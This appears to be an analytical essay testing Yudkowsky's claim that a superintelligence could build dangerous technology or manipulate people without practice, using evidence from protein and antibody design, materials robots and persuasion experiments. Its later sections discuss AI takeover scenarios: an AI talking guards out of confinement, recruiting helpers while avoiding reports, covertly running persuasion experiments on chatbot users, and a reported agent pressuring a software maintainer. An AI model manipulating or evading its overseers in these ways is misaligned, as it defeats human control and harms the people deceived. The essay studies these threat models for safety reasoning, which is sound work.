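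The critic considers the objection that people build some complex things correctly the first time. An experienced engineer can design an elaborate circuit board that has a good chance of working when it is first switched on. But she uses chips that behave very predictably within their specifications, because their makers have studied them thoroughly. Suppose her board needs all 100 of its parts to behave as expected. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance of doing so, the board has a 90 per cent chance of working first time. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the board's chance is about one in 38,000. Nobody sells well-tested parts for the kind of molecular machines Drexler imagined.

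If the critic is right, developers have more time than Yudkowsky thinks. They could keep an AI away from the laboratories it would need, perhaps for years, while they study and improve it. The critic does not claim that a misaligned AI would be harmless without nanotechnology. They also expect their argument to weaken over the coming decades if robots and automated factories become good enough to do the experiments.

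Yudkowsky replied that in 2008, people who reasoned this way told him a superintelligence could never solve protein folding, which means predicting the shape a protein will take. He had claimed only that it could do so for special proteins chosen because they were easy to predict. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, later predicted the shapes of natural proteins. He thinks the critic's reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold even more firmly than it rules out nanotechnology.

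This is a good reason not to trust anyone's intuition about what a superintelligence can't calculate. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large collection of directly relevant data, protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. That puts it at grade 2 for prior testing, existing observations only. No such collection exists for dry, stiff molecular machines. A commenter in another of Yudkowsky's discussions described what does exist as a mess of papers from different laboratories with different equipment. A superintelligence could list all the possible worlds that fit those papers and still not know which one it was in. Predicting a protein's shape is also easier than designing a protein that does a new job.

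Another reader replied to the critic that a designer needs detailed simulations only for a few basic components. She can then combine those components without simulating their electrons again, just as circuit designers use transistors without simulating the silicon. This would save a huge amount of computing, but it works only if the components behave the same way together as they do apart. The carbon-placing tools did not, because each was stable alone but two would fuse, although a simulation did reveal this problem.

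The critic's most persistent opponent compares the critic to someone in the 1500s who insists that nobody will ever know what the Sun is made of because nobody can go there and take a sample. This is a fair warning against saying "never". But when asked, in effect, whether a superintelligence could design working nanobots before running any experiments, the opponent would not bet either way at even odds, and would choose "yes" only if forced. Odds only slightly better than even are weak support for the argument in *AGI Ruin*, if that argument is meant to depend on the AI succeeding on its first attempt.

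Yudkowsky and Soares give as their best guess, on the If Anyone Builds It page, that a superintelligence could work out molecular nanotechnology with some testing. The difficulty seems to them to be mostly a matter of thinking, and they don't expect the testing to take very long. They also note that a technology can be physically achievable but beyond the reach of the first AIs that are smarter than people. They say their book's argument does not depend on nanotechnology, and its main scenario leaves it out.

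The defender also suggested building experiments into the plan, so that the AI would not have to wait for results and send new instructions each time. A system might try several versions of a step and continue with whichever one worked. This is a sensible way to reduce the need for prediction, but the plan would still rely on trials, which would take place during the first build instead of before it. The designer would also have to know in advance what success looked like and how to respond to each kind of failure.

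### One bad step and many possible plans

In 2023 titotal divided the takeover scenario in *AGI Ruin* into five stages and asked whether an AI could complete each in its first few tries with almost no experiments. He thought persuading someone to help would be easy, but designing the first working machine was unlikely to be feasible, because predicting how a whole device will respond to its surroundings is much harder than predicting a protein's shape. He argued that the plan is infeasible if any stage is.

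Long plans can easily fail even when no stage is hopeless. A plan that needs five stages to succeed, each with an 80 per cent chance, has a 33 per cent chance overall. If one of those stages has only a 5 per cent chance, the overall chance falls to 2 per cent.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's view reply that the AI does not have to use this plan, because it could search an enormous number of plans for one that avoids the weak stage. This is a fair point, and it makes a flaw in one published scenario weak evidence against the others. But the search helps less the more the plans have in common. Suppose ten plans differ in every later stage but all need the same kind of first machine, and there is a 20 per cent chance that anyone can design that machine without experiments. Then the chance that at least one plan works is at most 20 per cent, however many plans of the same kind the AI considers.

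Even with many plans to choose from, an AI has to try several if its calculations pass many that would fail, as simulators often do with new materials. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "it only takes one success", and they point out that the many hopeless aircraft designs of earlier centuries did not make aeroplanes impossible. But would-be aviators learned that many of those designs were hopeless by trying to fly them. If an AI's first failure would alert everyone, it could not keep failing for as long as they and their successors did.

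The boldest forecast in this debate does not assume that the first attempt succeeds. A commenter on titotal's history of the diamond project imagined a million superintelligences with an obedient nation at their command, and guessed that they had about a 50 per cent chance of making a very powerful nanofactory within a few years. The chance that it would be made of diamond-like material was more like 5 per cent. The commenter thought that the group would come up with clever ideas easily and would run short of laboratory data or computing power first. In titotal's view, an AI working in secret would run short of experiments. It would have to work at the pace of human laboratories or get people to build automated ones, and he thought that the construction alone could easily take more than a year.

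## How often computer-made designs work when first built

The closest measured evidence on first attempts comes from laboratories that make computer-made designs and count how many work. Most of it concerns proteins and builds on the success of AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that Yudkowsky cites against people who told him no AI could ever work out a protein's shape.

### What AlphaFold 2 learned from

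A huge number of possibilities is poor evidence that a problem is out of reach, since a program may find a way to avoid searching them all. If each of the 100 amino acids in a small protein can take three positions, the chain has about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. A computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need about 10^28 years to check them all. AlphaFold 2 doesn't search this way. In 2020 it predicted the shapes of proteins that experimenters had solved but not yet published, and for many of them it came close to the accuracy of an experiment.

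AlphaFold 2 avoided the search by using protein structures that experimenters had measured and the sequences of billions of natural proteins. According to *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026), it learned from those sequences roughly which shapes have low energy. Suppose two amino acids lie far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may keep working only if the other becomes smaller. Across many species the two will tend to change together, and a program that detects this can infer that they touch. It doesn't need to simulate the physics, because the sequences that survived evolution already reflect which combinations work. AlphaFold 2 does worse on "orphan" proteins, which have no known relatives to compare.

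### Newer models on unfamiliar molecules

AlphaFold 3 (2024) and its rivals also predict how a protein binds a small molecule, such as a drug. In results first released in 2025, Škrinjar and colleagues tested four of these models on 2,600 protein-and-molecule pairs made public after September 2021, when the models' training data ended. The models did well on pairs that resembled their training data, but their accuracy fell as the resemblance decreased.

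A physics-based program that received each protein in its correct shape did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar pairs, so the unfamiliar ones were not harder in themselves. More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem. The training data for a later model, Boltz-2, included nearly two more years of structures, over 25,000 in all. This made some of the unfamiliar pairs familiar, but on the rest Boltz-2 did no better than its predecessor.

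Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, looked for the cause by disrupting the proteins' binding sites. One test used an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the enzyme help to hold the negatively charged ATP. The researchers removed those charges by replacing every amino acid in the binding site with glycine, the smallest one. All four models still put the ATP in the same site. The researchers then disrupted the binding sites in a standard set of 285 protein-molecule pairs and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. It left the molecule in the same place in more than half of the cases it had originally got right. The models seem to recognise the protein and reproduce the usual answer, which is little use to a designer who wants to know what a change to the protein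 will do.

Structure-prediction programs can still do well when only the small molecule is new. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with 489 unpublished structures of one protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, each with a different molecule attached. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70 per cent of the molecules correctly, compared with 40 per cent for a physics-based program, and its accuracy did not depend on how closely a molecule resembled those in its training data. But the protein was not new, and all the molecules bound at the same site. When a molecule made the protein change shape, AlphaFold 3 usually missed the change. It predicted 4 of the 19 cases in which the protein's backbone twisted and none of the 20 in which a loop swung open.

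Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, claims that its private system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar pairs in Škrinjar and colleagues' collection. The trade article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the success rates as 50 per cent for the new system and 23.3 per cent for AlphaFold 3, and adds that the company has disclosed little about its method. The test group is also small, with only 76 pairs listed in Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public copy of the test. If the claim holds up, the poor results on unfamiliar molecules were due to a weakness of the earlier models rather than a limit on what a program can predict.

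### Antibodies from one round of tests

Design goes further than predicting structures that already exist, because the designer must propose a molecule that nobody has made and find out whether it works. Antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to bind intruders, are especially hard to design because the parts that bind are flexible loops. Before 2025, computer methods rarely produced more than one working antibody per thousand designs, so laboratories had to screen thousands or millions of designs to find a few that worked.

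Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) describes a model, Chai-2, that did much better. The company chose 52 target proteins that had no public antibody structure. It gave the model each target's structure and up to four places on its surface to aim at. A second program ranked the designs, and for each target the laboratory made and tested up to 20 of the best in each of two antibody formats. There was only one round, and for nearly every target it was the company's first attempt. Of 701 designs, 109 (15.5 per cent) stuck to their targets, and 26 of the 52 targets had at least one success.

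The targets were new in that the company had excluded close relatives of proteins with known antibodies. Of the 43 targets that did not resemble any such protein even distantly, 24 had at least one success. The model did even better on miniproteins, which are smaller and more rigid than antibodies. Of 111 miniprotein designs for five targets, 75 bound, and all five targets had successes.

These figures come from the developer, Chai Discovery, and cover only binding. The company had not yet confirmed that the antibodies bind their targets at the intended place, or measured whether they clump together or survive heat, which a drug developer would need to know.

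### Why twenty tries did not rescue the hard targets

The laboratory found at least one design that bound for 50 per cent of targets, fewer than expected if every design had an independent 16 per cent chance of binding. With 20 designs per target, the chance that all would fail is 0.84^20, or about 3 per cent, so 97 per cent of targets should have had a success. The laboratory tested only 13 or 14 designs per target on average, which lowers the expected figure to about 90 per cent, or somewhat less because some targets had far fewer designs than others.

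The successes came in clusters. For one target, all 15 designs in one of the formats bound. If each had a 15.5 per cent chance, that would happen less than once in a trillion attempts. If we count each target separately in each format, there are 61 cases, and 23 of them account for 101 of the 109 successes:

| | Cases | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two designs bound | 23 | 267 | 101 (38%) |
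| One design or none bound | 38 | 434 | 8 (under 2%) |

Sorting the cases by their results exaggerates the differences between them, because some would do better than others by luck alone. But luck alone would not explain why half the targets had no working designs.

Chai Discovery suspects that the success of its designs depends strongly on how accurately its model predicts structures. If the model is wrong about how a target's surface would fit an antibody, all 20 designs may share the mistake. If designs for a hard target bound at the old rate of one in a thousand, 20 tries would have a 2 per cent chance of producing a success, and the laboratory would need 693 tries for an even chance. If the mistake makes every design the model proposes fail, more tries won't help until somebody corrects it.

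### Virus genomes and a materials robot

A complete genome is a harder test than an antibody because many parts have to work together. In 2025 researchers obtained 16 working viruses that infect bacteria from roughly 300 that AI models had written, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. King, Driscoll and colleagues also report 16 in the peer-reviewed account, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. That is a success rate of about 5 per cent, the rate we would expect if a genome needed ten independent things to go right and each had about a 75 per cent chance.

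The most quoted success rate for materials is much higher, but it does not measure first attempts. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported in 2023 that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71 per cent) in 17 days. According to Chemistry World, the A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day, which comes to about 357 experiments, or six for each compound. It used the results of earlier experiments to plan later ones.

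Other chemists soon questioned whether the robot had made the reported materials. It identified each powder by its X-ray scattering pattern, which a program interpreted. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the A-Lab to illustrate the pitfalls of automated discovery. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's scientists, conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better (VentureBeat, *AI meets materials science*).

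In their later *Author Correction* to the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues checked the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. If that leaves 57 targets, the confirmed rate is 63 per cent. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, so the rate is weak evidence about compounds that nobody has made.

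Most of the robot's claimed results held up, but the dispute showed a risk for any system that learns from its own trials. If it classifies a failure as a success, it will learn something false, and more trials may only reinforce the error.

### What later rounds add

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) shows how much a designer can gain from a second or third attempt. AI agents designed short strands of genetic material meant to bind to a chosen target. They produced about 1,000 strands per round and received the laboratory's measurements before designing the next batch. For myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, 20 of 196 new designs bound in the first round (10.2 per cent), 9 of 244 in the second (3.7 per cent) and 184 of 549 in the third (33.5 per cent).

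The fall came when an extra test began to weed out strands that stuck to the laboratory's materials instead of the myoglobin. Feedback may not explain all of the later rise, because after the first round the researchers also replaced a general AI system with one that had specialised tools. They did check whether existing prediction programs could have replaced the laboratory, and the programs did worse.

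AI can also improve the first selection of compounds to test. In *MoLRSI* (2026), 17 of the 107 compounds chosen by an AI agent (15.9 per cent) stopped a common bacterium from growing at the required dose, compared with 21 of the 241 chosen by experts (8.7 per cent). By a simple calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. The two sets also come from separate studies, whose laboratory methods may have differed. The AI probably has an advantage, but its size is very uncertain.

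Some published "hit rates" involve no laboratory tests. *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026) scored a set of 21,784 protein designs by computer. 33 per cent counted as hits on one scale, and 19 per cent on a stricter one. Neither figure is comparable with the 15.5 per cent of Chai-2's antibodies that bound in a laboratory test.

### Parallel tries and stages in series

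An antibody designer tests many designs side by side and needs only one to work, whereas someone building a complicated machine may need every stage to succeed. If there are 20 stages and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole process succeeds about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). It is therefore less likely to work than a single Chai-2 antibody is to bind, even though each stage is far more reliable than one of those antibodies.

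Checking the work between stages helps a great deal. If the builder can detect a failed stage and repeat it once, each stage has a 99 per cent chance of success and the whole process has an 82 per cent chance. If she can repeat stages as often as she likes, she will need about 22 stage-runs on average to finish, compared with about 164 (eight complete runs) if she finds out only at the end whether everything worked. Repeating a stage is only possible if the failure leaves the rest of the work intact, which is easier to arrange for a chemical sample than for a rocket in flight.

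Trying several designs at once helps less when their failures share a cause, as they did with the hard antibody targets for Chai-2. In a process whose stages must all work, failures with a shared cause can do less harm than independent ones. If all 20 stages depend on a single assumption that has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and nothing else can go wrong, the whole process has a 90 per cent chance of working. A plan's reliability therefore depends on how its possible failures are related, which the success rates of its separate parts don't show.

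### What a far stronger designer could expect

A superintelligence could probably exceed the present rates on the same tasks. For antibodies, the rate has already risen more than a hundredfold over earlier methods, without any trials on the new targets. For miniproteins, Chai-2's rate is 68 per cent, so a laboratory that made two designs would have about a 90 per cent chance that at least one would bind, if failures were independent.

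A superintelligent AI might also be better at predicting which of its designs will fail. If 16 of its 100 designs would work, it could succeed on the first attempt by identifying one of the 16 before building anything. Current models can do this a little. Given one correct and one incorrect placement from the tests by Kim and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's confidence score would be higher for the correct one about 76 per cent of the time. But if a model's errors come from a false assumption about the target, its confidence may rest on the same assumption.

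The usefulness of a given success rate depends on how much choice the designer has. If she needed an antibody for any one of Chai-2's 52 targets, a single round would be more than enough. If she needed one for a target picked at random from the list, her chance would be one in two. If she needed antibodies for five such targets, her chance of getting all five would be about 3 per cent.

All these designers also worked with materials that people or evolution had already tested extensively. Chai-2 learned from thousands of measured protein structures, and the A-Lab drew on past chemical data. Chai-2's success on new targets is good evidence that a designer can skip trials of a new combination when it has plenty of data on how similar parts behave. Designers lack such data for dry molecular machines, so neither the 5 per cent for genomes nor the 68 per cent for miniproteins tells us how likely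 those machines are to work when first built.

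## Predicting and influencing people without practice

An AI has a great deal of data on how people behave, and far less on how dry molecular machines do. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could influence people and design such machines without practice. In his main scenario, the AI must find someone to mix proteins for it. He also expects a system much smarter than people to be able to talk its way out of confinement.

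How hard it is to influence people without practice depends on the task. A charity that wants larger donations only has to raise the average, while a thief who needs a particular guard to open a particular door has to influence that one person, perhaps with a single chance. Yudkowsky also expects a superintelligence to find ways of influencing people that no human has ever used. A good record in fundraising would be little evidence for that.

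### The practice that models already have

Language models learn from an enormous written record of people arguing, selling, apologising and lying, often with the other person's reply. Developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin* (item 20 in MIRI's copy) that raters make systematic errors, so a system that learns to predict their ratings will also learn to predict their errors. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the system can learn to sound confident.

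Once a model is in use, far more people talk to it. Hundreds of millions of people converse with general-purpose chatbots each week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). A company that tried two wordings of a request on a million users each could detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points in how many agreed, and it might have the result within a day. A laboratory that needs a week to test one molecular design learns far more slowly.

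Developers can also train models on the results of experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and the training improved predictions for studies the model had not seen.

Ordinary persuasion is therefore not a new domain for AI. It belongs at grade 4 for prior testing (repeated full trials), although those trials involved other people. The listener is new each time, and the request may be too. A model has read many arguments about taxes, but probably very few examples of an AI persuading its own supervisor to switch off a monitor.

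### Debate champions and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers measured how much more each group of persuaders shifted its listeners' ratings than the control chat did.

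| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
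| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, and the best could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the skill of each of the 275 people in the first two experiments. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI average.

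In the fourth experiment, each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded only 6 more listeners in every hundred to give anything, and the rest of its lead came from larger gifts.

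Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would be a problem for an AI that needed somebody's lasting loyalty, though not for one that needed a single favour today.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. Its average message had 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7.

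Groups that made more factual claims changed more minds, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI won by making more of them. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, which puts it between 4 and 5. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though, because the restricted AI made more than twice as many as the coached debaters and persuaded no better.

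The claims did not have to be true. Listeners were about as likely to feel that a persuader had lied to them when few of the claims were false as when many were (the correlation was 0.05). An AI that isn't restricted to accurate claims therefore has more claims to choose from.

None of the models had practised on these particular listeners, so in one sense each conversation was a first attempt. But the researchers had told the models to rely on information because earlier experiments had found this worked best. The listeners were also paid volunteers chatting with strangers in text. Human persuaders may do better against AI face to face, or when the listener already trusts them.

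### Forecasting experiments that nobody has published

To influence people in a new situation, an AI must predict how they will react to something it hasn't tried. Researchers can test this ability by asking models to forecast the results of experiments.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the parts of Americans in 70 survey experiments. In a typical experiment, two groups read different messages, and the effect is the difference between their answers. Across 476 effects, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation remained high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended.

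A model's predictions can correlate highly with real results and still have large errors. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is twice the real value. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were also around twice the real ones in the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) adds that a model's ranking of several treatments is less precise than it looks. A planner could use such forecasts to choose the better of two messages, but not to be sure that it would be effective enough.

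Other early results were also strong. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* that GPT-4 matched 119 experts in forecasting one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual results, compared with 0.87 for the experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy on 276 experiments that observed people's behaviour in real settings. The model was less accurate on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The 276 experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the model's training data may have included some of the results.

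*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models only on studies whose results first became public after a model's training data ended, so that they could not recall the results from training. The models worked from the researchers' published plans, without internet access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts about the results of 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. On a school test where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, those errors would be about half a mark and four fifths of a mark.

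The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate, which matters to anyone deciding whether to risk a first attempt. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75 and 83 per cent of the results.

More capable models predicted only slightly better. After Vivalt subtracted the chance variation in the studies, Astra's average squared error on the newest papers was 0.0145, compared with 0.0149 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Astra had done far better than Opus 4.6 on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The prediction comparison rests on only 19 papers, but it suggests that greater reasoning ability may not help much when the study plan leaves out necessary facts. Vivalt also found that models tended to do better when the researchers had described their study at greater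 length.

AI also seems to forecast world events as well as the best people, but no better. Vivalt cites a July 2026 article in which the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models had probably drawn level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on its ForecastBench test.

### From an average to one person

A group's average behaviour is easier to predict than one person's because chance differences between people tend to cancel out. Suppose a message raises everyone's chance of signing a petition from 50 to 58 per cent. If 10,000 people read it, the number who sign will very probably be between 5,700 and 5,900. But anyone who predicts that a particular reader will sign has a 42 per cent chance of being wrong.

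Knowing a lot about a person can improve predictions of their answers only modestly. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, then asked it to answer as that person would in 19 new studies. The model's answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real ones. If answers follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people gives the higher answer about 56 per cent of the time. With only 14 facts about each person, such as age, sex and income, the correlation was 0.145.

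These models date from 2025, and later ones may get more out of the same answers. Peng and colleagues also mention an earlier study, based on two-hour interviews, that reported a much higher correlation. That study calculated the correlation across questions for each person, so a model could score well by knowing which statements nearly everyone agrees with. But a manipulator choosing between two guards needs to know how they differ.

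The Fragile Families Challenge tested how predictable people's lives are. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 American families, from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. In the results, published in 2020, the best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. The teams used older methods than today's, but no method could have predicted an event that left no trace in the data, such as a later quarrel with a landlord. The teams also had to predict six years ahead, while a manipulator may need to predict only a few minutes ahead.

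To tailor an appeal to one person, a manipulator also needs to know which appeals work on which kinds of people. When an appeal's effect depends on the kind of person who receives it, statisticians call this an interaction. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) reviews one attempt to repeat published experiments with participants simulated by AI models. The attempt reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 27 per cent of the interactions. Interactions are hard to reproduce with real people too, so flaws in the models may not fully explain the lower figure.

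As an extreme case, one of Yudkowsky's critics imagines an AI that chats with an employee for a week and must then guess the employee's password, of up to ten letters and digits, on the first attempt. Counting capitals, there are 62 choices for each character and about 8.5 × 10^17 possible passwords. The critic's figure of about 10^14 is close to the count for ten lower-case letters alone (26^10, or 1.4 × 10^14), which is some 6,000 times smaller.

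The exact count doesn't matter much, because people don't choose passwords at random. Even if the chat let the AI narrow the list to 10,000 equally likely candidates, which would be remarkable, its first guess would fail 9,999 times in 10,000. If it could do the same for a million employees at different companies, it would get about a hundred passwords right with one guess each.

In another version, the password is the name of the employee's first cat, which his family got from a stranger. If he never mentioned the cat, no analysis of the chat would reveal its name. But the example assumes the AI can only analyze a finished chat. If it were still talking to him, it could ask about his pets.

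Influencing someone also takes less precision than guessing a password. A salesman doesn't need to know which objection a customer will raise if he has an answer ready for each likely one. The first conversation with a person can include several small trials. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments averaged about six and a half exchanges per conversation, so it could try another argument when one failed.

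Even so, the AI often failed with individuals. Of the listeners who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of human persuaders. As with the antibodies, an AI with this success rate would do far better if it needed to persuade any one of several such opponents than if it needed to persuade all of them. The listeners also risked nothing by changing a rating, whereas a guard who opens a door against orders may lose his job.

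### Influences that nobody has used

Item 36 of *AGI Ruin* describes an advantage that Yudkowsky calls "magic", which is stranger than having good arguments. He imagines showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study it and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know.

He argues that people understand their own minds just as poorly, citing optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and the afterimages left by bright light. A superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at noughts and crosses, where both sides can know everything relevant. But he expects it to win a contest over a human mind, using methods its victim could watch without understanding. He concludes that confinement can work only on relatively weak AIs, because "the human operators are not secure systems".

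This is a good reason not to assume that human judgement is hard to break. But the inventors of the air conditioner, which looks like magic to an onlooker, relied on generations of experiments with gases, and they could build prototypes and see which ones failed. If nobody understands minds well, the books and conversations an AI learns from won't explain them well either. A way of influencing people that nobody has used has left no record of its effects, so the AI would have to infer the method from related facts or discover it by experimenting on people.

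A widely used chatbot could do such experiments by varying its wording slightly across millions of conversations and looking for unexpectedly large effects. Each user would see only an ordinary chat. This makes item 36 more plausible as a claim about what an AI could eventually learn, but it doesn't support the idea that an AI could do it without practice.

The phenomena Yudkowsky lists also fall far short of controlling what somebody does. An afterimage makes people see a patch of colour that isn't there, but it doesn't make them hand over a key. People have tried to manipulate one another for as long as they have been able to talk, so somebody would probably have noticed if a simple form of words worked on nearly everyone. This objection is weaker against methods beyond human ability, such as adjusting every pixel of a moving image in response to the viewer's eyes.

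Researchers could look for evidence of what Yudkowsky describes by comparing an AI with skilled human persuaders. The AI's conversations would be held to the same length and speed as the people's, but it could choose its own methods. Experienced persuaders would then review the conversations. If the AI did far better and these experts could not tell why, or even which conversations had worked, it might have found a new way to persuade people.

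Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to such a test. Its restricted AI had no advantage over the coached debaters, which counts against the idea that current models already have a secret method. However, the researchers had told the AI to persuade with information, so it was unlikely to try anything else, and it was far from superintelligent. Researchers can't ethically run the most relevant trials, in which an AI would try to induce mania or break down someone's judgement, so direct evidence about item 36 is likely to remain scarce.

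### Many targets and one alarm

An AI that fails with one person can try another, as long as the first doesn't raise the alarm. Suppose each person it approaches has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to help and a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, and otherwise does nothing. If it approaches people one at a time and a single report would stop it, the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

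5 ÷ (5 + 2) = 71 per cent

Having more people to approach can't raise the chance above this figure, because each new approach also risks being reported. If the AI needs five helpers, the chance falls to 19 per cent. If people report 10 per cent of approaches instead of 2 per cent, its chance of finding even one helper is 33 per cent.

The AI could write to 100 people at once instead. It would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one helper, but also an 87 per cent chance that at least one person would report it. It could still succeed if the helper acted before anyone followed up the report. Fraudsters send millions of messages and keep operating despite many complaints, partly because nobody connects the complaints. But a company watching for an escape attempt by its own AI might need only one report to act.

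Yudkowsky's protein scenario requires only an easy kind of influence, because any of many people could be the helper, the job could look like ordinary paid work, and the helper need not know that the customer is an AI. The critic with the password example thinks careful research could reduce but not eliminate the risk that someone in the laboratory becomes suspicious.

An AI that needs a particular person's cooperation has a harder task, because it can't try somebody else. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer without success. The people guarding a powerful AI would also know that it might try to persuade them, and they could tell each other what it had said. If each of two guards had a 10 per cent chance of giving in, requiring both to agree would reduce the AI's chance to 1 per cent, provided they decided independently.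 If any argument that persuaded one would also persuade the other, the chance would still be 10 per cent.

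## How far thinking can replace testing

An AI that has to win over one particular guard may get only one chance, but most engineering projects allow more than one attempt. Yudkowsky and his critics agree that a superintelligence would need some physical tests to build something new. They disagree about how many tests it would need and how long those would take. Depending on who is right, people might have a few weeks or several decades to notice such a project.

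### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast.

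Some argue that a good enough thinker could also shorten the testing itself. Sometimes old observations already contain the answer, or a quicker test would be just as reliable. The thinker could also run many quick, unreliable tests at the same time. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if all 25 tests use mouse cells to test a drug meant for people, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

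Another method is to combine tests, though this makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose one of 128 ingredients spoils a mixture. Someone who tests them one at a time might need 127 tests. She could instead make seven mixtures at once, each containing 64 of the ingredients, with no two ingredients going into exactly the same set of mixtures. The pattern of spoiled mixtures then identifies the harmful ingredient in a single round. This works only if she is right that a single ingredient is responsible. If two ingredients do harm only when they are together, the pattern could point to a third that is harmless.

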